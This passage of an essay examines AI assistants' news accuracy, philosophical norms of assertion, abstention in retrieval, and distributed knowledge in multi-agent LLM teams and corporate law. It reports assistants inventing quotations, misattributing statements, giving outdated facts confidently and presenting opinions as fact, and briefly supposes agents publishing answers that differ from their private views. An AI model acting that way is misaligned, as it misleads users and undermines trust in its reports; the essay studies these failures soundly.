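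Afterwards 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added value judgements that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. At least one significant problem appeared in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems affected 31 per cent, and accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20 per cent.

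| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Missing context | Opinion given as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 6% |

The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18 to 22 per cent of answers. Gemini did much worse overall because of its sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 per cent instead of 45. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers, and in 54 per cent it used a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" that was wrong or impossible to check. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to the request for a broadcaster's sources by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. People who don't make this request might see the problem less often.

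The test has other limits. The journalists were partly judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the EBU wants regulators to hold AI companies to account. Nobody rated human-written summaries in the same way, so we don't know how many problems these journalists would have found in them. The overall rate ranged from 26 to 67 per cent between broadcasters, which could reflect the language, the assistants' access to sources or the strictness of the judges.

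The models are also old, since ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o. By the BBC's own measure, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent about six months later. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that her research company repeated the test in Poland and got similar results.

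### What the assistants asserted

Some of the claims had no support. Perplexity's answer to a question about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors included two quotations that were not in the cited articles or anywhere else the BBC looked. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, later got his news from seven chatbots for a month. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that Grok told him a missing toddler's mother had abandoned the girl by a highway to go on holiday, which no news outlet had reported.

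In other cases, assistants attributed real statements to the wrong source. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the cited article attributed the remark to Ukraine's economy minister. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported the criticism. In another case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the website, he had not.

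Outdated claims were common too. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. More recent models still make such mistakes. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Full Fact found many of the answers reliable, but its chief executive complained that the chatbots gave right and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

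Finally, assistants presented opinions as facts. Copilot stated that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's account, and several economists had refuted it.

These mistakes call for different remedies. Copilot could have corrected its claim about tariffs by adding "according to the White House", whereas the answer about the Pope needed newer information. The invented quotations should not have appeared in any form. But in each case, the assistant stated as fact something it was not in a position to know.

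### The knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defended the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. For a speaker $S$ and a proposition $p$,

$$S \text{ properly asserts } p \;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ knows } p.$$

The rule requires people to assert only what they know, but not to assert everything they know. Williamson thought the rule was part of what makes a speech act an assertion rather than, say, a guess. Someone who lies or speaks carelessly is still making an assertion, but an improper one.

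One argument for the rule is about lotteries. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, which has been drawn but not announced. A given ticket has a 99.9999 per cent chance of having lost, yet it seems wrong to tell its owner flatly "Your ticket lost". Once the result is published, a friend who has read the winning number in a newspaper can say so, even if newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in a million. The obvious explanation is that the friend knows the ticket lost, while someone relying only on the odds doesn't.

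The second argument is about sentences such as "Leo is the Pope, but I don't know that he is". This could easily be true of someone, but it sounds absurd for that person to assert it. If asserting the first half requires knowledge, then in the second half the speaker admits to not meeting that requirement. Williamson also pointed out that people often challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", taking for granted that the speaker knows.

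The arguments support some strong requirement on assertion, but it isn't clear that the requirement is knowledge. A critic can say that the lottery player lacks the right sort of reason to believe the ticket lost, and that "How do you know?" is just a way to ask for reasons. People also often assert things on weak evidence, such as who will win an election, and some philosophers conclude that a speaker only has to believe what she asserts.

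Another objection is that the rule is too harsh on people who are merely unlucky. If, a minute after Francis died, a teacher had told her class that he was Pope, she would have broken the rule. Williamson answers that she would have had a good excuse, because she reasonably thought she knew. ChatGPT had no comparable excuse on 28 May, because the news was more than five weeks old and the assistant could search the web.

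The lottery example also matters for how companies defend their products. An accuracy rate of 91 per cent, like the one Oumi measured for Google's overviews, is a reason to expect the next answer to be true. If Williamson is right, that rate alone does not make it proper to assert the answer. A relevant, reliable article might make it proper, just as the newspaper does for the friend.

### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

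Jennifer Lackey argued in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that people can properly assert things they do not know. Her best-known example is Stella, a schoolteacher who rejects evolution because of her religious faith but recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports it. Stella thinks her duty as a teacher is to present what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so she does not know it, yet she seems to have done what a good teacher should. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion.

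She proposes a weaker norm with two parts. It must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, and she must assert it partly because it is reasonable to believe. Stella meets both parts, because the evidence makes it reasonable for her to believe in evolution even though she doesn't. Someone who repeats a well-supported claim only to win an argument fails the second part.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that Stella is speaking for her school, or for science, and that her sentence amounts to "According to biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she does know. The reply is plausible for a lesson that follows a textbook. It is weaker if a pupil asks "But is it true?" and Stella answers "Yes", because then she can hardly be reporting only what others think.

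The example has a close parallel in retrieval. Suppose a model's weights encode that Francis is Pope, a search returns an article about Pope Leo XIV, and the model answers "Leo XIV". If the model's beliefs are whatever its weights encode, it has asserted something it does not believe, and the knowledge norm forbids the answer. This is clearly the wrong result, since the user needs that answer. One solution is to accept a norm like Lackey's. Another is to count what the model has accepted in its context among its beliefs, so that it can know that Leo is Pope.

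Lackey's norm would not excuse the mistakes about the Pope. Copilot's answer contained the date of Francis's death, which made it unreasonable to believe he was still in office. Her norm is more lenient with a system that relies on a careful, recent article that turns out to be wrong, because believing such an article can be reasonable.

It is less clear that the norm helps a machine with no beliefs. Stella can believe in evolution, and the evidence gives her reason to. If a language model can't believe anything, nothing is reasonable for it to believe, and it fails Lackey's norm as well as Williamson's.

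### Three ways to report the same item

When someone asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied, "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006. Copilot could have worded the claim in three ways, each of which requires it to know something different.

1. "A vaccine trial is under way in Oxford." The assistant has to know that a trial is taking place now, and an article almost twenty years old cannot show this.
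2. "According to a BBC article, a vaccine trial is under way in Oxford." The assistant has to know only what the article reports, which it can learn by reading it. It needn't know whether there is a trial.
3. "I found one report of a vaccine trial in Oxford." The assistant has to know what its own search returned, including that only one of the results reported a trial.

The assistant could know that the second and third versions are true, but they would still mislead a user who assumed the article was recent. Adding "from 2006" would prevent this. The knowledge norm doesn't require the date, because it covers only what a speaker asserts and not what hearers will conclude. An assistant therefore also needs a rule against leaving out facts that would change how a user understands the answer.

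Attribution is not automatically safer either, because it replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a source. In the EBU's test, the assistants had more trouble with sources than with facts. ChatGPT's sentence about Zelensky was false only because of the attribution. Claims about searches can be false too. Perplexity said that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject.

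An assistant should not attribute everything, either. Someone who begins every story with "I've heard that" can spread any rumour without asserting it. If a user asks who the Pope is, the assistant should give a name and a source to check, not a survey of what websites report. Attribution is most useful when the assistant knows what the source reports but not whether it is true, as with the White House's account of its tariffs.

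### Who is speaking?

The knowledge norm applies only to assertions, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems make any. Schlangen (2025) argues that only persons can assert, so chatbots produce only "loose talk". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the outputs have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. On that view, ChatGPT's sentence about the Pope was not a false statement because it had no literal meaning, yet a reader could understand it and come away with a false belief. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe and connects them with how people learn from scientific instruments.

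In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those it deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, but further training for correctness, or for agreement with sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function. The second requirement reflects the fact that assertion is a social practice. People enforce its rules by withdrawing trust or damaging a speaker's reputation, which matters to a human speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that current models fail this requirement. Users' complaints can lead a company to retrain its model, but this is a weak form of sanction because the user can't impose it and it may take effect long after the conversation.

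Others look for something between assertion and mere output. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller defended the idea of quasi-testimony, in which a device can do something like testifying without being a person with moral worth. They also noted that machines' statements were scripted and tied to particular contexts, which is much less true of today's assistants. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) starts from the weighty arguments for and against the view that chatbots can assert, and proposes treating them as "proto-assertors", a category it draws from the way children learn to assert.

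In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Philip Nickel argued that law or convention can assign responsibility for a machine's speech to someone else, as happens when one person speaks as another's proxy. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. The Munich court assigned responsibility in a similar way when it treated Google's overviews as the company's own content.

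How the knowledge norm applies depends on which of these views is right. If the assistant itself asserts, it must know what it states, and we must decide whether the assistant is the bare model, the model with its context or the deployed system. If it only quasi-asserts or proto-asserts, developers can still use a similar rule to guide its training, much as parents teach children not to claim things they haven't checked but don't blame them as they would an adult.

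On the proxy view, a press officer can properly announce a minister's decision if the minister knows the announcement is true. But presumably nobody at OpenAI read ChatGPT's answer about the Pope before the user did. If OpenAI was the speaker, then, strangely, it asserted something that many of its employees knew to be false, although none of them lied. The norm makes more sense when applied to what the company could know in advance, such as whether its assistant reliably updates facts about who holds an office. Until the assistant does, OpenAI could restrict what it states without qualification.

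If nobody asserts anything, the norm does not apply to the answer itself, but it does apply to a user who repeats to a friend that Francis is Pope. That user may also attribute the claim to the wrong speaker. In BBC research from the same period, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### Declining to answer

An assistant that doesn't know the answer can obey the norm by declining to give one. The assistants in the EBU's test refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, down from 3 per cent in the BBC's first round. The EBU also cites a finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that chatbots left 31 per cent of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. Some of the change is welcome, since refusals can be mistaken too. Copilot, for example, refused to discuss a well-known Norwegian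 case about a doctor accused of abusing patients. But the BBC's journalists complained that an assistant tried to fill a gap with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know".

Retrieval itself may be part of the reason. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Retrieval made the models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain when they should have. When the text was insufficient, they still answered many questions correctly, presumably from their weights or by guessing, and invented answers to many others. Even with sufficient text, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

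The norm is hard to apply when a model answers correctly but its documents don't contain enough information to support the answer. If the model's weights contain the answer, perhaps the model knows it and may assert it. But a user who sees the answer next to a list of documents will assume it came from them, so the model should make clear that the documents don't settle the question.

Whether a model abstains can also depend on the form of the question. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) removed the text accompanying the questions and counted how many answers changed to abstentions. Flan-T5, an older model from Google, often abstained on open-ended questions but changed none of its answers on two sets of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o changed more of its answers to abstentions on those two sets than any other model in the study.

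More recently, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions under four conditions, each with room for five passages. In the first condition, the passages supported the right answer. In the second, the researchers replaced two of the five with passages that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. In the third, the answer was missing. In the fourth, the researchers changed the right answer in one passage to a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four that contained no answer. The models had to choose "answer" or "abstain" and give their confidence from 0 to 100.

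Replacing two good passages made little difference. With one set of instructions, the share of the models' answers that were exactly correct, excluding abstentions, fell from 56.9 to 54.9 per cent. The misleading passage was the serious problem, and instructing these models to abstain did not protect them from it. Larger models may do better, since their weights are more likely to contain the right answer.

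The study counts abstaining as the right response to the misleading passage. This fits the knowledge norm, because nobody can know a false answer. Lackey's norm is harder to apply, because one passage gives a plausible answer and the other four don't contradict it, so a person who read all five might reasonably believe it. Both norms would permit the reply "One of the five passages gives this answer, and the others don't mention it". The study allowed only an answer or an abstention, so it couldn't show whether the models would have replied this way.

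Choosing good sources in advance prevents some false answers, but a news assistant still needs to decline some questions. ChatEurope (2026), a news chatbot run by a group of European media organisations, answers only from a curated collection of their articles and links to them. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. Its makers found that this works when the articles contain the answer, but that many users want advice about their own situation, which news articles can't give. If someone asks how a new EU rule will affect her pension, the chatbot may know only what the articles report about the rule. It should tell her that, and say that it knows nothing about her pension.

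## Knowledge spread over several cooperating agents

A chatbot that knows an EU rule and a user who knows her own pension may be able to work out together what neither knows alone. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of a US Navy ship, which he called the *Palau*, had to combine information in this way every few minutes to work out their position when sailing close to land.

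Two sailors stood outside, one on each side of the ship, with telescopic sights mounted on compasses. A recorder in the pilothouse told them by telephone which landmarks to look for and when to take a reading. Each sailor reported his landmark's bearing, its direction from the ship. The recorder wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew them as pencil lines on a chart.

A single bearing shows only that the ship is somewhere along a line. If a lighthouse is due north, the ship is on the line that runs south from it. If a church tower is also due east, the ship must be where that line crosses the one running west from the tower. The crew normally took a third bearing as well, because a line that passed far from the crossing point revealed a mistake.

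The sailor who sighted the lighthouse knew only its direction, while the plotter, who hadn't seen it, knew the ship's position. Hutchins called this kind of thinking, spread over several people and their instruments, distributed cognition. He argued that a team can have abilities its members lack, and that these depend on how the team is organised. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the crew had to correct every bearing by hand. After dozens of attempts, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic that nobody had planned.

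### A research team made of AI agents

Anthropic described a similar division of labour in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research and gives parts of it to subagents, which search the web in parallel. Each agent is a run of a language model with its own context, so what one agent reads reaches another only through a message or a shared file.

| Step | On the *Palau* | In Anthropic's system |
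|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | The plotter and recorder know which landmarks they need | The lead agent has the question and a plan, which it saves in a memory store |
| Gathering | Each sailor knows one bearing | Each subagent has the pages it found |
| Passing on | The recorder has all the bearings | The lead agent has the subagents' findings, but not every page behind them |
| Combining | The plotter knows the position | The lead agent has an answer |
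| Checking | A third line exposes errors | A separate agent matches claims with sources |

Suppose a user asks which of two carmakers has more factories. One subagent finds that the first company has 14, and another finds that the second has 11. No agent in the system can know the answer until the lead agent receives both numbers.

A plotter receives the complete bearing, but a subagent usually condenses what it has read, and the lead agent can't use details the subagent left out. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) points out that what each subagent knows at the start depends on the prompt the main agent writes for it. In early versions of Anthropic's system, vague instructions led subagents to repeat each other's searches. Anthropic still reported that the team did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own research test, though such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an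 ordinary chat.

### Distributed knowledge in logic

On the chart, each bearing rules out every position that isn't on its line, and the ship is at the one position that no bearing rules out. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, uses the same idea. It represents what an agent knows by the set of possibilities that the agent can't rule out. Write $W_i$ for the set belonging to agent $i$. The agent knows $p$ if $p$ is true throughout $W_i$, and a group $G$ has distributed knowledge of $p$ if

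$$p \text{ is true in every possibility in } \bigcap_{i\in G} W_i .$$

In words, $p$ holds in every possibility that no member can rule out. Suppose one agent knows that an airline has cancelled a flight ($p$), and another knows that if the airline has cancelled it, the passenger is due a refund ($p \rightarrow q$). There are four possibilities:

| Flight cancelled? | Refund due? | Can the first agent rule it out? | Can the second? |
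|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The first agent can't rule out the second row, and the second agent can't rule out the fourth, so neither knows that a refund is due. But only the first row is consistent with the agents' combined knowledge, and a refund is due in that row. The two agents therefore have distributed knowledge of $q$.

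Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses placed this notion at the bottom of a scale in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). If the second agent tells the first about the refund rule, someone in the group knows $q$. If the first then sends the conclusion back and the message arrives, everyone knows $q$. But the first agent may not know that it arrived. Common knowledge requires that everyone knows $q$, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each of these implies the next:

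$$\text{common knowledge} \Rightarrow \text{everyone knows} \Rightarrow \text{someone knows} \Rightarrow \text{distributed knowledge}.$$

Halpern and Moses proved that agents can't create common knowledge by exchanging messages that might get lost, however many confirmations they send. Cooperating agents can usually work without common knowledge, but they need more than distributed knowledge.

Distributed knowledge requires no communication. If the first agent were a traveller in Lima and the second a lawyer in Oslo who had never heard of her, they would still have distributed knowledge that she was due a refund. An AI system whose knowledge was divided in this way could tell her that it didn't know. Under the knowledge norm, that reply would be right, because no part of the system that writes replies had the answer.

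The logic also assumes perfect reasoning. An agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic counts as knowing everything that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has proved. The logic is a poor fit for retrieved information too. If one subagent accepts a page that names Francis as the current Pope and another accepts a page that names Leo, no possibility is consistent with both pages. Every statement is then true in all the remaining possibilities, because there are none, so the pair would count as agreeing on every statement. Strictly, this can't happen with knowledge, which has to be true, but a system can't tell which of its pages are true just by reading them.

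Some distributed knowledge would even disappear if the agents shared it. For example, the first agent might know that the airline has cancelled the flight and that the second agent hasn't heard. If the first agent tells the second, it is no longer true that the second hasn't heard. Distributed knowledge is therefore best understood as a standard for comparison. It describes what ideal reasoners could infer from a group's information, and experiments can measure how far short real groups fall.

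### What the agents have to tell each other

Agents that communicate can still fail to combine their knowledge if they exchange the wrong information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the shop delivered. Together they have distributed knowledge of whether the delivery was correct. But if the two types are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whatever it has seen. If they exchange only these estimates, they learn nothing, and the one bit of information needed to tell whether the connectors match is lost.

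In a fuller version of this test, the agents also compared requirements such as capacity and temperature. Combining their probabilities by the best available rule gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Similarly, the sailors on the *Palau* were right to report bearings rather than their opinions about where the ship was. Probabilities were sufficient in another task, where three agents read independent sensors on the same machine.

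An agent also has to work out which facts its partner needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with up to 64 entries, and their messages had to fit into 64 tokens. When the first agent began by stating the code, the team answered all 100 questions correctly. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, the team answered 74 correctly.

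An agent can receive a complete message and still answer incorrectly. A more compact format let the second agent send a whole manual of 1,024 entries, but the model that read it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason. The tasks are artificial and have exact answers, and most of the results come from two mid-sized Qwen models, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

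### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile experiment. Everyone in a group receives shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also receives facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the right option only by combining all these facts. Human groups tend to discuss what they all knew beforehand and often choose wrongly.

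Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the experiment into a test for language models called HiddenBench, with 65 tasks. In one, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

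- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which is still accessible by car. No private fact is enough by itself, just as neither agent in the airline example could work out alone that a refund was due.

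Across 15 models, agents chose the right option 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in groups, 31 points below its score with all the facts. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested groups of four people, who chose correctly 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent on the same tasks, although they did better than people when they had all the facts.

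To find out where pooling failed, the researchers changed the way the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a reason against the favourite | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

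The models could evidently combine the facts once they had them. In ordinary discussion, weaker groups agreed on an option such as East Town before the private facts came up. More discussion didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 did worse after 20 rounds than after 15, and groups of seven agents gained almost nothing from talking.

The design may exaggerate the problem. The standard prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and didn't tell them that their information differed. An agent that treats its briefing as shared has little reason to repeat it. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their score on three tasks from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7. The limit on message length may explain some of the remaining gap, since agents did much better when everything was disclosed automatically than when they were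 told to share it.

Newer models have the same difficulty, but better-organised discussion nearly removes it. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on HiddenBench with a program managing the conversation. After each message, the agents report how likely they think each option is. The program then chooses who speaks next and asks that agent for new evidence, an explanation of its disagreement or a challenge to the leading answer. It doesn't supply facts or answer the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.1 per cent when agents took turns, 95.4 per cent when each agent had all the facts, and 100 per cent with the program.

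On average, the best version of the program scored 83 per cent, compared with 26 for taking turns and about 70 for agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them. Some of the advantage over the fully informed agents must come from the discussion. Nearly all the program's scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that Babu and colleagues tested it on 45 of the tasks, so the comparison may not be exact. The improvement over taking turns is too large for this to explain, and it supports Hutchins's view that organisation can give a team abilities its members lack.

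In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that agents gather enough information but fail to integrate it. They split data among 2 to 100 agents and gave them 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number in all the data. The best of three models, DeepSeek V3.1, succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time. The failure to integrate shows on the simplest tasks, for example, where this model scored 88 per cent for partly correct work but succeeded only 62 per cent of the time.

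That gap is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because the partial score on these tasks counts agents whose answers are close to the truth, and an agent can be close without having all the data. Full success also requires every agent to submit the right answer, so the test measures whether every agent knows the answer, and a team fails if only one has worked it out. Still, Liu and colleagues may be right that integration is harder in their tasks, since sorting a list split among 50 agents takes far more work than noticing that a rising river will flood a bridge.

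Training can improve how agents share knowledge. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, reward an agent for sharing a true fact according to how much it helps the agent's teammates. If the fact raises the probability a listener should assign to the right option from 1/4 to 1/2, it is worth $\log_2(0.5/0.25)=1$ bit, and with two such listeners it is worth 2 bits. Repeating something the listeners already know earns nothing. After training on simple tables of ratings, three small models improved on all seven collaboration tests that were not part of their training, including HiddenBench and Silo-Bench.

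### When does a group know something?

The four agents in the evacuation task have something close to distributed knowledge that North Hill is the right choice. But if they all vote for East Town, it would be odd to say that the group knew this. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of group belief and knowledge with stricter conditions than the logical one.

Margaret Gilbert's account in *On Social Facts* (1989) is based on joint commitment. A group believes $p$ if its members openly commit themselves to believing $p$ as a body. A hiring committee can believe that one candidate is the best even if some members privately prefer another. A member who then contradicts this view while speaking for the committee owes the others an explanation. For the group to know $p$, the belief must also be true and suitably grounded.

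Anthropic's research system fits this account poorly. Its subagents receive tasks and return findings, and they may not know that other subagents exist, so it is hard to see what they have jointly committed to. The agents in HiddenBench fit it better, because they discuss the options and often announce their agreement, but they have no enforceable obligations to each other afterwards.

Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's joint commitment account can't distinguish a group's belief from its lie. Suppose a tobacco company's directors all know that smoking is dangerous but agree that the company will maintain that it is safe. On Gilbert's account, the company seems to believe that smoking is safe, so its statement is sincere, which is clearly wrong. The same problem could arise with AI agents. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent writes down a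 private best estimate and a separate answer to publish to the group. If every agent published one answer while privately favouring another, their public agreement would be poor evidence of what the group believed.

In *Social Knowing* (2010), Alexander Bird argues that knowledge in a society or organisation must have a function like that of knowledge in a person, but that no particular member has to have it in mind. A scientific community can know a result that is in its journals even if everyone who once read it has died, because the community's procedures tend to produce true results and other scientists can find and use them.

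Bird's account fits the *Palau* and the research system well, since both, when they work properly, have reliable ways of producing a result and passing it to whoever needs it. The account also gives a sensible result for HiddenBench, because facts that ordinary discussion fails to bring out are not available to the group in the way that a journal article is available to scientists. It has difficulty with a finding that a subagent saved in a shared file and the lead agent never opened. If the file is like a journal article, the system knows what is in it even while giving the user an answer that contradicts it. Lackey similarly objects to Bird that such knowledge has no connection with what the group does or asserts.

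Bird's account also demands less understanding than Hila's (2024). In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila argues that knowledge requires grasping the reasons for a claim, and that language models reliably pass on information for which other people have already established the reasons. By that standard, Anthropic's system could pass on the community's knowledge to a user without adding to it.

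In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Lackey requires more from the members. Roughly, a group has a justified belief only if enough of the members with authority over the matter justifiably believe it, on grounds that fit together. In addition, if the members shared all their relevant evidence and considered it rationally, as their roles require, the result must not undermine the belief.

The evacuation group that agrees on East Town fails the last condition, because full disclosure would reveal that the fire has blocked the truck in the tunnel. The group also doesn't know that North Hill is the right choice, because no member believes that it is. In the research system, the lead agent is the obvious member with authority, so its belief is the one that counts. That belief would be unjustified if a subagent left out a page that refuted the final report, even if the report looked reasonable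 to the lead agent.

Counting the agents that agree on a claim is not enough to establish it, because subagents that repeat the same press release are no more independent than web pages that copy each other. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of groups of agents with a shared memory, advises designers not to present the number of agents that stated a fact as evidence for it when the agents' sources aren't independent.

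Anyone who thinks models have no beliefs will conclude from Lackey's account that a team of models knows nothing. Her disclosure condition is still useful because developers can test for it. They can give a fresh run of the model every document the subagents found and see whether it reaches the same conclusion as the team. If it doesn't, either the subagents left out something important or the model has trouble using so much text at once. HiddenBench's version with automatic disclosure is close to such a test.

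### What a company knows

Courts sometimes have to decide what a group knows. One approach attributes to a company only the state of mind of the people who direct it. English law applied this approach in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), where the manager of a single supermarket did not count as one of those people. American courts have sometimes gone much further under the doctrine of collective knowledge, which adds together what different employees know.

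The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, then the bank knew them all. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

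The doctrine comes close to treating distributed knowledge as knowledge. Its best defence is that a company could otherwise avoid knowing anything inconvenient by dividing the information among its staff. But it can attribute guilty knowledge to a company when nobody had combined the information or had any reason to. In 2010 another American appeals court rejected an instruction to pool employees' knowledge in a case about false claims for government money. It was concerned that a company could be found to have acted knowingly when no employee had.

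Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company knows when its information is spread over employees, databases and AI systems. The proposal draws on Clark and Chalmers as well as the collective knowledge doctrine. It gives each procedure $\pi$ that the company could use to establish a fact a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_\pi=\frac{1}{1+T/\tau}\,(1-\varepsilon_{\text{ret}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{gen}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}).$$

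$T$ is the time the procedure is expected to take and $\tau$ is a reference time that depends on the context. The three error rates are for retrieving information, generating an answer and verifying it. The company's score is its best procedure's score, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which can be higher when more is at stake.

Perrier illustrates the measure with two imaginary companies searching the same 62 documents. On one question, both found the evidence without error. The company with an AI system took 2.06 simulated seconds and scored 0.83, while the one with a keyword search took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, only the faster company counts as knowing the fact. If its AI system were wrong 15 per cent of the time, the company would still count as knowing, with a score of 0.83 × 0.85, or about 0.71. Under this measure,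 a fast system that makes mistakes can therefore count as knowing something when a slightly slower one that makes none does not. A longer reference time would correct this example, but a court would need some principle for choosing that time.

The formula also has no term for the procedure's result. Perrier gives a low score to the claim that a medical device is safe when the manufacturer's monitoring system shows that it fails twice as often as its safety limit allows. But under the formula, a fast and reliable test scores equally well whatever its result. To measure knowledge, the formula would have to require that someone had run the test and that the result supported the claim.

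The score does measure how easily a company could find something out. This is relevant to constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to those who ought to have known. Perrier distinguishes this from actual knowledge, for which the company must have run the procedure, and from wilful blindness, in which it deliberately avoids an easy and reliable check. These distinctions are more useful than a single threshold for knowledge. Suppose a bank's AI system can retrieve both a teller's record of a large withdrawal and the rule that requires a report, but nothing has ever prompted it to compare them. The bank doesn't know that it has to report the withdrawal, but if comparing the two would take seconds, it has little excuse for not knowing.

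## Asking a model where its answer came from

If the bank's AI system did report the withdrawals, an investigator might ask whether it had relied on the teller's records. The system would answer, but it could be wrong. People also make mistakes about where they learned something, and psychologists call the process of working it out "source monitoring".

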